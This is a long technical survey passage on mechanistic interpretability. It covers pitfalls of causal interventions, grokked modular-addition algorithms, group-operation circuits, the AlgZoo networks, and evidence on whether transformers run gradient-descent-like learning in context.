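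In normal use, only the third neuron carries the input to the output. The first affects nothing, and the second never changes. The direction seems to carry the input because intervening on it gives the right output, but the intervention works through a connection that is otherwise inactive. DAS could easily select this direction, because it searches for directions that give the right output under intervention.

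One check is to remove the part of the direction that is disconnected from the output, here the first neuron, and repeat the swap. The second neuron is 0 in both runs, so the swap no longer has an effect. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real language models. Makelov and colleagues attributed one published result to an inactive pathway, and Wu and colleagues rejected that interpretation in 2024.

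Interventions often put a network into unnatural states. Suppose all its normal states lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found such shifts with all three popular methods they tested, including a version of DAS. Many of the shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others activate hidden pathways, or have no effect in one context but change the answer in another.

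Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in several contexts. Researchers can also check whether the intervention switches on neurons that are normally silent, or move the altered state back towards natural ones. Another safeguard is to train DAS with a penalty on the distance between each swapped state and the average of natural states in which the algorithm's variables have the intended values. In an artificial test, this cut one measure of the shift from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy, and the alignments worked better on new classes of data. None of these safeguards is certain to work, because even small shifts can activate hidden pathways.

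DAS's training objective causes a related problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, investigated why swapping a learned part of a network's state often changes the output more than swapping the whole state. On CausalGym, a benchmark of language tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as the whole-state swap. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has three times the effect of the whole, the rest must therefore push the output back by about twice the whole's effect. They found roughly this pattern just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on a film-review task.

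The usual training objective for distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps rewarding a larger effect, so DAS tends to select parts of the state whose influence the rest of the state normally cancels. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the whole input, and most of the excess effect disappeared. They recommend always reporting the effect of swapping the whole state for comparison, since that swap involves no training. Interchange-intervention accuracy can fail to reveal the problem because it usually records only which answer scores highest, not by how much.

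### Networks with known algorithms

Jonas and Kording argued that researchers should test their methods on systems they already understand. For transformers, they can do this with Tracr, a compiler that translates programs written in the language RASP into transformer weights. RASP's operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. "Select" determines which positions attention reads, "aggregate" combines the values at those positions, and element-wise operations correspond to the feed-forward layers. A researcher can apply a method to the compiled network and compare the results with the original program.

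Compiled weights don't look much like trained ones, so a method that works on compiled networks might fail on trained ones. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, provides more realistic networks by training them to follow known programs. Geng and colleagues used ten of these networks in their tests of faithfulness. In one test, ablation with zeros gave an altered circuit a higher score than the known correct one in 72% of comparisons, although the altered circuits reproduced the network's answers far less often. Ablation with resampled values did so in only 1% of comparisons, and ablation with averages never did.

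*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that these collections test only whether a method can locate a circuit. It builds on InterpBench to also test whether a method can explain what the circuit's parts do, using the RASP programs as the correct answers.

Another approach is to train networks designed to be human-readable. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted a transformer so that every part reads particular variables and writes its result to its own slot. Each of the main attention heads must also read from exactly one position. After training, software converts the network into a Python program that behaves identically.

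In the simplest example from Friedman and colleagues, the network receives a sequence of letters and numbers and must output the number that followed the final letter's earlier appearance. For a1b2b2a, the answer is 1. The learned program first copies each token to the next position, so the position holding 1 also stores "a". The position holding the final "a" then finds the position that has stored "a" and outputs the number there. Researchers can debug such a program with ordinary tools. But Friedman and colleagues restricted the network in advance so that it could learn only readable programs, and their results therefore don't show that ordinary training produces them.

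In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) took small transformers trained in the ordinary way and rewrote each one as an equivalent program in a variant of RASP. The full program grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they used interventions to remove everything that made little difference. They accepted the simplified program if it gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. For networks that also worked on inputs longer than those in training, the result was often a short, readable program, such as one that finds the most common symbol by counting.

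The method found no such program in networks that failed on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that these networks rely on more tangled mechanisms. A limitation of the method may also partly explain the result, because it replaces one of the transformer's standard operations with a simpler approximation that tends to be accurate in the networks that handle longer inputs.

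## Small trained networks taken apart completely

Researchers have come closest to describing a trained network's whole procedure when the network is small and its task is mathematics they already understand. The best-studied example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In addition modulo 12, 8 + 6 = 2 because the count starts again after 12.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113. They trained the main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

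The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not seen. Its accuracy on these rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such late jumps in 2022 and named them grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turned numbers into angles and added the angles. With modulus 12, each step is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which makes 8 the point (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 the point (−1, 0). Two trigonometric identities then give the cosine and sine of the total:

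cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, the angle for 2. To pick an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total. The candidate 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998, very close to the right answer's 1. The network therefore does the same calculation at several frequencies and adds the scores. On the 12-hour clock, a second circle with steps of 150° instead of 30° would give the neighbours −0.87, cancelling their first score. The right answer would then score 2 and the best wrong answer 1. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies.

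They had four kinds of evidence for this account:

- **Periodic weights.** Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had a noticeable presence in the table that turns numbers into activations, and later parts of the network made significant use of five.
- **The output step.** The weights that turn neuron activations into scores read almost exclusively from ten directions, two per frequency. Activations along these directions closely followed the cosine or sine of the total angle, which explained 93% to 98% of their variance.
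- **Single neurons.** For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.
- **Ablation.** Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse. Removing everything except those five reduced its error measure by 70%.

The ablation result is the most persuasive, because deleting everything the account leaves out should have hurt the network's performance if the account were missing something important.

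Knowing the five frequencies also let Nanda and colleagues follow how the algorithm developed during training. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually built the rotation method, while its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks did not grok. At least in this task, weight decay favours a compact algorithm over a table of memorised answers, as theory suggests.

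### The clock and the pizza

Rotation requires the network to multiply a number that depends on one input by a number that depends on the other. Attention can do this because the shares it assigns depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network with fixed shares to add modulo 59, and it still learned the task well.

They named the rotation method the Clock. They named the new method the Pizza because it works with points inside the circle. The Pizza averages the two points. For 8 and 6, the average is (−0.75, −0.43), at 210°, halfway between them. Doubling that angle gives 420°, equivalent to 60°, the angle for 2. The doubling needs only absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and a pair of relu neurons can compute an absolute value.

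The method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 4 average to the centre, and so do 11 and 5, although the pairs sum to 2 and 4. The Pizza's scores should therefore shrink as the inputs get further apart, by a factor of |cos((A − B)/2)|. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. One circle gave 33% accuracy and three gave 91%, because each circle fails on different pairs of numbers.

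Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. By their measures, the algorithm that networks learned changed sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed a higher share before it changed. But these comparisons covered only networks that arranged the numbers in circles. By a strict criterion, such networks made up just 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of how those networks worked for later.

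### Attempts at a common description

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

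In the networks, a neuron is active when the answer lies within a particular arc of its circle. Circles with different frequencies order the numbers differently, so each arc contains a different set of candidates, and only the right answer is in all of them. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, because the sets need not be exact remainder classes. They prove that the number of frequencies required grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By their formula, six random frequencies modulo 113 give at least a 90% chance that the right answer will outscore every other by a tenth of its own score, and Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies.

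This description is deliberately abstract. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures. Clock and Pizza networks could therefore share the template but compute the sum differently.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a Clock and a Pizza published by Zhong and colleagues and examined all the neurons of one frequency together, just before the relu. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the Pizza's disc. They found the same pattern in hundreds of networks they trained themselves, and concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

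If they are right, attention mostly adds the two points, and the neurons do the rest of the combining. Nanda and colleagues' account would then be correct about the circles, the frequencies and the final scores, but wrong about how the angles are combined. Four kinds of evidence, including successful ablations, did not rule out a mistake about this central step.

Later work has found related methods in other networks and tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. Modular multiplication had seemed to need a more complicated algorithm, because the networks appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent complexity to the choice of coordinates. Modulo 7, every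 number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying numbers means adding exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network's features become simple again.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Clock addition is a group operation, and so is combining two shuffles into one, as in the cup problem. Five cups have 120 possible shuffles, so a network that learns to combine them must handle 14,400 pairs.

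Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that such networks generalise the rotation method by representing each shuffle as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues disagreed in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), having found no evidence of matrix multiplication apart from one trivial case. On their account, neurons respond to whether the combined shuffle belongs to certain sets, called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the first cup to third place. The network then counts how many of these sets each candidate answer shares with the correct answer.

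Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. Three cups can illustrate their own account. Suppose the first shuffle swaps places 1 and 2, and the second swaps places 2 and 3. The circuit has a neuron for every combination of starting place and finishing place. Each neuron uses two numbers: the place where the first shuffle puts a cup from the starting place, and the place from which the second shuffle moves a cup to the finishing place. The neuron subtracts the first number from the second, applies relu, and subtracts the result from the score of every answer that moves a cup from that starting place to that finishing place.

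| Start | Place after first shuffle | Finish at 1 (must be at 1) | Finish at 2 (must be at 3) | Finish at 3 (must be at 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right answer moves 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. Its penalties are always 0, because the two numbers are equal for the right answer. The other five shuffles have total penalties of 1 or 2. A real network can use any three different values instead of 1, 2 and 3. The same circuit for five cups needs at least 25 neurons.

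Wu and colleagues tested the competing accounts by trying to turn each into a proof of the network's accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculated the margin by which it scores right answers above wrong ones. They then calculated the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must be right. A good explanation should make this quicker than trying every input. In their account, symmetry makes all 14,400 input pairs equivalent for the idealised network, so checking its answers takes a single forward pass.

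They applied this to 100 networks trained on five cups. Trying every pair took 2.2 seconds per network on average and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. The proofs based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. For most of the others, they guaranteed nothing. Inspection showed that many of these networks broke the account's rules, for instance because some of the neurons were missing. Proofs based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network.

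A failed proof doesn't refute an explanation, because the researchers may have been too pessimistic when they translated it into a bound. But causal interventions had been too lenient a test. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, the results pointed in the same direction as before. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since examined why training produces such structures.

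### AlgZoo

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest one the center's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights, and that they failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

Their standard is unusually strict. An explanation must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. In practice, they ask whether the estimate is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computing. Such estimates would help predict failures too rare to appear in a sample.

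They test for full understanding with "surprise accounting", which measures surprise in bits. Each fact about the weights that the explanation relies on adds to a total according to how unlikely it was to hold by chance: 1 bit for a probability of one half, 11 bits for 1 in 2,048. The total also includes any surprise that remains in the network's actual accuracy, given the explanation. It should be no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights.

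One of the smallest networks has ten weights and two neurons. It reads two numbers in sequence and must give the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers is the smaller. A perfect version is easy to build by hand. After reading x, its neurons hold relu(x) and relu(−x). After reading y, they hold relu(y − x) and relu(x − y). The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for the second position is the reverse. With inputs 3 and 5, the neurons go from (3, 0) to (2, 0). The first position scores 2 and the second scores −2, so the network correctly picks the first.

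The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights are less tidy. The difference between its scores is a multiple of x minus a multiple of y, and the multiples depend on which region the inputs fall in. In four regions the multiples are unequal, but always in a way that favours the right answer. In two others they need to be equal, and they are, to about 1 part in 2,000. From this, the Alignment Research Center calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

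| What the explanation checks | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of four is larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which multiple is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| That the multiples nearly match in two regions | about 22 bits |

The total of 40 bits is plausibly about what training needed to find the weights, though nobody has measured that directly.

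Checking every region works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The 32-weight network reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. Explaining it required using approximate symmetries among its neurons.

The 432-weight network uses 16 neurons to find the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Some of its parts are clear. One neuron holds the largest number before the current one, and another holds how much the current number exceeds it, if at all. For the inputs 3, 5, 4, the pair goes through (0, 3), (3, 2) and (5, 0), and its sum is always the largest number so far. Three more neurons build on this pair. But most of the other 11 are densely connected to one another, and the approximate descriptions are less accurate for the more complex neurons. Two readers tried to explain the network in comments under the post. One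 fitted a simple formula that explained 99% of the variance in four neurons, and the other described how the final state encodes positions as a kind of spiral. Both said their accounts were incomplete.

The organisation's later results concern untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, reports estimates that beat sampling for wide networks with random weights. The organisation has since launched a public contest to improve these estimates. Its researchers call random networks the "base case" and expect trained ones to be much more difficult.

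### From small networks to large ones

Modular addition is strong evidence that training can produce a general algorithm. The network was trained on fewer than a third of the pairs, with no information about circles or angles, and researchers can identify the quantities it computes for the rest. This doesn't show that large models mostly work this way, because these networks had one exact task, a small set of possible inputs and, usually, thousands of passes through the same data with weight decay. Even in this simple setting, many of Zhong and colleagues' networks solved the task in ways that nobody had described.

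Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Nanda and colleagues' network has more than 200,000 weights, but a few formulas cover most of them because clock addition is so symmetric. Finding the second-largest number has much less symmetry. The standards for an explanation also differ, since a description that explains 95% of the variance in a network's scores may still not predict how often the network is wrong.

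Nanda and colleagues' analysis took a lot of manual work, and they thought larger models would require automation. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this in *Opening the AI black box*. Their software converted small recurrent networks into Python programs and succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. More recent systems use language models to propose and test explanations. As Barez and colleagues point out, this approach assumes that human analysis is the bottleneck. The disputes over Clocks and cosets suggest that telling a correct explanation from a plausible one is another bottleneck. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that evaluation methods have to keep up with the growing number and complexity of the explanations automated systems produce.

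Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo. Hilton therefore argues that researchers will probably need to find it easy to understand networks with a few hundred weights completely before they can do the same for a model with billions.

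## Learning algorithms found inside the forward pass

The networks that learned clock addition carry out one fixed calculation. In-context learning is more flexible, because the examples in the prompt change how a transformer handles the next input. The most developed claim of nested computation is that the transformer does this by running a learning algorithm similar to gradient descent on the examples.

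Most of the evidence comes from linear regression. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), whose set-up later studies adapted, a prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs, x and y, followed by a new x. In every pair, y is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by a hidden weight. Every prompt has new hidden weights, so the network can't memorise them during training and has to acquire a procedure for working them out. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes this as "learning a learning algorithm from data".

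### A gradient step as an attention layer

Suppose x is a single number and the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query 3. The hidden rule is y = 2x, so the answer is 6. Gradient descent can find it by starting with the model y = wx, with w = 0, and reducing the squared error

L(w) = ½ Σ (w x_i − y_i)².

The slope of this error is Σ (w x_i − y_i) x_i. At w = 0 the slope is −Σ y_i x_i, so one step with learning rate η gives w = η Σ y_i x_i. The prediction for a query x_q is then

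η Σ y_i (x_i · x_q).

An attention layer computes the same expression if each x_i is a key, each y_i is a value and x_q is the query. The scores are the dot products x_i · x_q, and the layer adds up the values, each multiplied by its score. The match is exact for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The learning rate is a constant in the layer's weights.

In the example, the scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the weighted sum of the values is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. A rate of 0.1 gives a prediction of 3.0. A second layer can take a second step. After the first step w is 1, which predicts 1 for the first output and 2 for the second, leaving remainders of 1 and 2. If the first layer stores these remainders in place of the original outputs, the second layer computes 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 and raises the prediction to 4.5. The network can do all this using only predictions and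 remainders, without computing w.

With a rate of 0.2, a single step gives exactly 6. With a rate of 0.4, w alternates between 0 and 4 forever. The ideal rate depends on the inputs, and here it is 1/(1² + 2²) = 0.2, but training fixes the layer's rate before the network sees the prompt.

This is harder when x contains several numbers. Suppose the squares of the first number add up to 100 across the examples, the squares of the second add up to 1, and the two are uncorrelated. A learning rate of 0.01 finds the first weight in one step but removes only 1% of the second weight's error per step, so halving that error takes 69 steps. Plain gradient descent is slow on data like this, which are called ill-conditioned.

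### Trained weights against constructed weights

The derivation shows that suitable weights exist. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) tested whether training produces them. They trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with ten pairs, where each x had ten numbers, and compared it with a layer whose weights they had constructed to perform one step of gradient descent. The two layers made almost the same predictions on 10,000 new tasks.

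Different algorithms can make the same predictions, so von Oswald and colleagues ran further checks. They corrected for differences in scale that don't affect the output, then averaged the trained and constructed weights. The resulting layer did as well as either original. When they drew inputs from a wider range than in training, the trained and constructed layers got worse in the same way, as one would expect if both had a learning rate that was now too high. Both layers also improved in the same way when applied repeatedly with a corrected learning rate.

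Comparing the weights themselves gives about the most direct evidence possible for a learned algorithm. But a single linear layer can compute only a narrow range of functions, so training could find little other than gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best such layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which can use different step sizes in different directions.

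Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant called GD++, which also shrinks the inputs before each step, most strongly in the directions where they vary most. It multiplies each direction by 1 − γs, where s is the sum of squares in that direction and γ is a constant. In the ill-conditioned example, γ = 0.009 multiplies the first number by 0.1 and the second by 0.991. Their sums of squares become 1 and about 0.98, so a single learning rate suits both. Ten adjustable constants were enough to match a five-layer network's predictions almost perfectly. However, averaging the trained and constructed weights made this network worse, so the evidence about its inner workings is weaker.

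The experiments so far put each x and its y in the same token, which ordinary prompts don't do. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network with softmax attention learned to copy neighbouring tokens together in its first layer. Its performance then jumped to the level of one gradient step, which suggests that only the second layer did the learning.

### Learning while predicting a sequence

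Training a network on regression prompts practically forces it to learn from examples. Language models are instead trained to predict the next token, so von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) used a task closer to that in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence. In the simplest sequences, each vector was the previous one multiplied by a matrix W, which was new for every sequence. In others, the network saw only part of each vector, or the rule was nonlinear.

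They proposed that the network treats each pair of neighbouring items as an example and fits a matrix Φ to them by reducing

½ Σ ‖s_{t+1} − Φ s_t‖²,

where s_t is the item at position t. It would first have to join neighbouring items, then optimise Φ, and then apply Φ to the latest item.

As the theory predicts, the first layer joined each item to the one before it. A probe could read the previous item almost perfectly from that layer's output at the current position. When the network saw only part of each state, the probe could read several earlier items. The theory predicts this too, because one partial observation is not enough to determine the next.

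A single layer of linear attention again learned weights that implement one step of gradient descent almost exactly. For a six-layer linear network, von Oswald and colleagues found a formula with 16 constants per attention head that could replace 3,200 weights, but they had trouble interpreting it as optimisation. They therefore used probes, which could decode the next item more easily with each layer. The same was true of the inputs corrected for ill-conditioning, which their theoretical optimiser computes as an intermediate step.

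Full seven-layer transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward layers showed similar patterns. As a sequence got longer, their error fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the theoretical optimiser. The match is more impressive because the researchers had tuned the optimiser for its own best performance, not to imitate the networks.

They also replaced individual softmax layers with linear ones trained to imitate them. From the second layer on, this made little difference when each item contained enough numbers. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the network finds the most similar earlier item and copies what came after it. An attention circuit that does this, called an induction head, needs the softmax to pick out one item sharply. Its predictions also get much worse as the items contain more numbers, whereas those made by fitting a matrix do not if the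 sequence gets longer in proportion.

For the full transformers, though, most of the evidence is error curves and probes, which don't show that the network uses what they detect. Replacing a layer with a linear one tests whether the layer's attention is close to linear. A gradient step requires this property, but other algorithms may have it too.

The trained networks could also do regression from examples, although they had seen only sequences in training. Their predictions were imperfect because they treated every two neighbouring items as an example. If a prompt presents (1, 2) and (2, 4) as the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, the network also treats (2, 2) as an example. The best-fitting line through the origin for all three pairs has a slope of 14/9 instead of 2. The networks' errors even rose over the first few examples before they fell. Large language models' errors sometimes follow the same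 pattern, and these false pairs are one possible cause.

### Rival algorithms

Gradient descent is only one way to solve a regression problem. Ridge regression calculates the answer directly, with a penalty on large weights. For a single input number, it gives

w = Σ x_i y_i / (Σ x_i² + r),

where r sets the strength of the penalty. With r = 0 this is ordinary least squares, which gives w = 2 in the running example. With r = 5 it gives w = 1 and predicts 3, just as one gradient step at a rate of 0.1 does. The two methods come apart if we remove the pair (2, 4): the gradient step then predicts 0.6 and ridge regression predicts 1.0.

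Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues compared trained transformers with several learning algorithms in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022). They first proved that a transformer can carry out gradient descent or ridge regression. When each input was a list of eight numbers, the predictions of a trained 16-layer model closely matched those of ordinary least squares. With fewer than eight examples, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. The model's predictions then matched those of the set whose squared weights have the smallest sum, which is the set least squares chooses by convention.

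With noise added to the outputs, the model's predictions matched ridge regression with the penalty r equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the hidden weights. These are the Bayesian predictions, which average over all possible weights according to how probable each is given the examples. They have the lowest expected error, so any network that trains well enough should approach them, whatever algorithm it uses. The match is therefore only weak evidence about the model's method, though it is strong evidence that the model learned well.

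The algorithm a model most resembled also depended on its depth. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. In a smaller problem, probes could recover the sum Σ x_i y_i from about the seventh layer and the fitted weights from about the twelfth, which is the order in which either algorithm would compute them. But the probes that worked best were small neural networks, which might have done part of the calculation themselves.

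Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deeper transformers use a method much faster than gradient descent. They mainly compare it with iterative Newton, which estimates the ideal learning rate from the inputs. When each example has one input number, let S be the sum of the squared inputs and m an estimate of 1/S. Each iteration replaces m with 2m − mSm. In the running example S is 5, so if m starts at 0.1, it becomes 0.15, then 0.1875, approaching the ideal 0.2. The prediction for the query 3 is 30m.

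| Prediction | Gradient descent, rate 0.1 | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| Fourth | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| Fifth | 5.813 | 5.9999 |

Each step of gradient descent halves the relative error, while each iteration of Newton's method squares it. Gradient descent therefore needs twice as many steps to match each further Newton iteration.

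Fu and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on inputs of 20 numbers and, for each layer, retrained only the final readout to measure how good a prediction that layer could support. From the third layer to the ninth, each layer improved the prediction about as much as three Newton iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. On ill-conditioned data, where half the directions had 100 times the variance of the other half, the transformer still did about as well as 21 Newton iterations. Gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge, far more than 12 layers could perform at one step each.

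These results nearly rule out plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't establish that the network runs Newton's method, since BFGS, another fast method, gave a similar match. They did prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton iterations.

The gradient descent and Newton's method explanations are closer than their names suggest. GD++ also corrects for ill-conditioning, and the optimiser in the 2023 paper by von Oswald and colleagues approximates the same inverse as Newton's method. Fu and colleagues report that Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) found a variant of gradient descent that mimics iterative Newton and converges as fast. Whether to call such a variant gradient descent is partly a matter of terminology.

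*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax attention may classify examples by kernel gradient descent, which adjusts a flexible function instead of a fixed list of weights. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) proposes mirror descent, another variant of gradient descent, for data that come from a mixture of sources.

### How the training data shape the algorithm

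Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* that training can make one layer of linear attention perform exactly one gradient step. The proof covers sequences in which every number keeps its size from one item to the next. It assumes that the numbers in the first item are independent and have an average of zero, along with some milder conditions. It also assumes a special starting point for the weights, though simulations with random starting weights gave similar results.

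Even then, the learned algorithm may work badly. If the first item comes from a normal distribution, the prediction is on average a fifth of the true value, however long the sequence, because the network uses one rate for every sequence. The right rate for a number of size m is 1/m², but for numbers with a variance of 1, training settles on a rate of 1/5, because large numbers dominate the squared error. The network then predicts a fifth of the true value for a number of size 1 and 1.8 times the true value for a number of size 3. It predicts perfectly if every sequence has just one nonzero number, always of the same size.

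Zheng and colleagues also proved that if every sequence starts with a list of ones, the trained layer does not take a plain gradient step. In simulations, its weights looked more like preconditioned gradient descent. So even in a single linear layer, the clearest case for inner gradient descent, whether the layer learns plain gradient descent depends on the data.

The data can determine whether a network learns from its context or just recognises something familiar. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of K Markov chains, tables that give the probability of each next symbol after the current one. A network can predict such a sequence by counting what has followed the current symbol. If B has followed A twice and C has followed A once, it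 gives B a probability of about 2/3 after the next A. It can also work out which of the K chains produced the sequence and use that chain's table, stored in its weights.

When trained on few chains, the networks learned to recognise them and failed on new ones. Above a threshold number of chains, they switched abruptly to counting, which also works on new chains. In a range above this threshold, they drifted back to recognition after longer training. With still more chains, they kept counting, probably because they could not reliably store so many tables.

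Gibson and colleagues found a different circuit for each strategy. In the counting networks, the second attention layer attended to symbols that had followed earlier appearances of the current one. In the recognising networks, it attended broadly and built a summary of the whole sequence, which later parts of the network used to select the probabilities. The team traced these circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with an average value. With minor adjustments, networks restricted to the traced connections kept much of their performance.

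Counting can be written as a gradient step. If each symbol is a list with a 1 in its own place and 0s elsewhere, the formula η Σ y_i (x_i · x_q) adds up what followed each earlier A. If B followed two of them and C followed one, setting η = 1/3 gives 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. "Counting", "an induction head" and "a gradient step" can therefore describe the same calculation, but recognising a stored chain is a different one.

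### Pretrained language models

A trained language model might learn from the examples in a prompt, recognise a task it already knows, or do both. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out that showing a transformer can simulate gradient descent does not show that language models do. They compared learning from a prompt with learning by gradient descent in the language model LLaMA-7B. They either put up to eight examples in the prompt with the question, or trained the model on the same examples by gradient descent and then asked the question alone. The tasks included sorting news articles by topic.

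Prompting and gradient descent produced clearly different accuracy and different lists of most probable next tokens. When the same examples were put in a different order in the prompt, the model's outputs were more similar to each other than to those from gradient descent. After gradient descent on eight examples, the model labelled 42% of the news articles correctly, and it needed hundreds of examples to do about as well as it did when prompted with a few. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may use the examples to recognise the task and then draw on what it already knows.

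They also point out that the order of the examples affects a language model's answers, but makes no difference to ordinary gradient descent, which adds up the errors on all the examples. Order affected the model's answers even more than it affected two training methods that are sensitive to order.

These results are good evidence that prompting LLaMA-7B is not equivalent to retraining it, but weaker evidence against the idea that part of the network fits a small model held in its activations. Shen and colleagues tried to test this idea by retraining only certain weights in one layer, but could not search every possible part. Sensitivity to the order of examples in the prompt rules out an exact equivalence, though a network could combine gradient steps with other processes that depend on order.

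They also object that the constructed weights are over 99.99% zeros in places, unlike those of real models. This is less persuasive, because a network that did the same calculation in rotated coordinates would have few zero weights.

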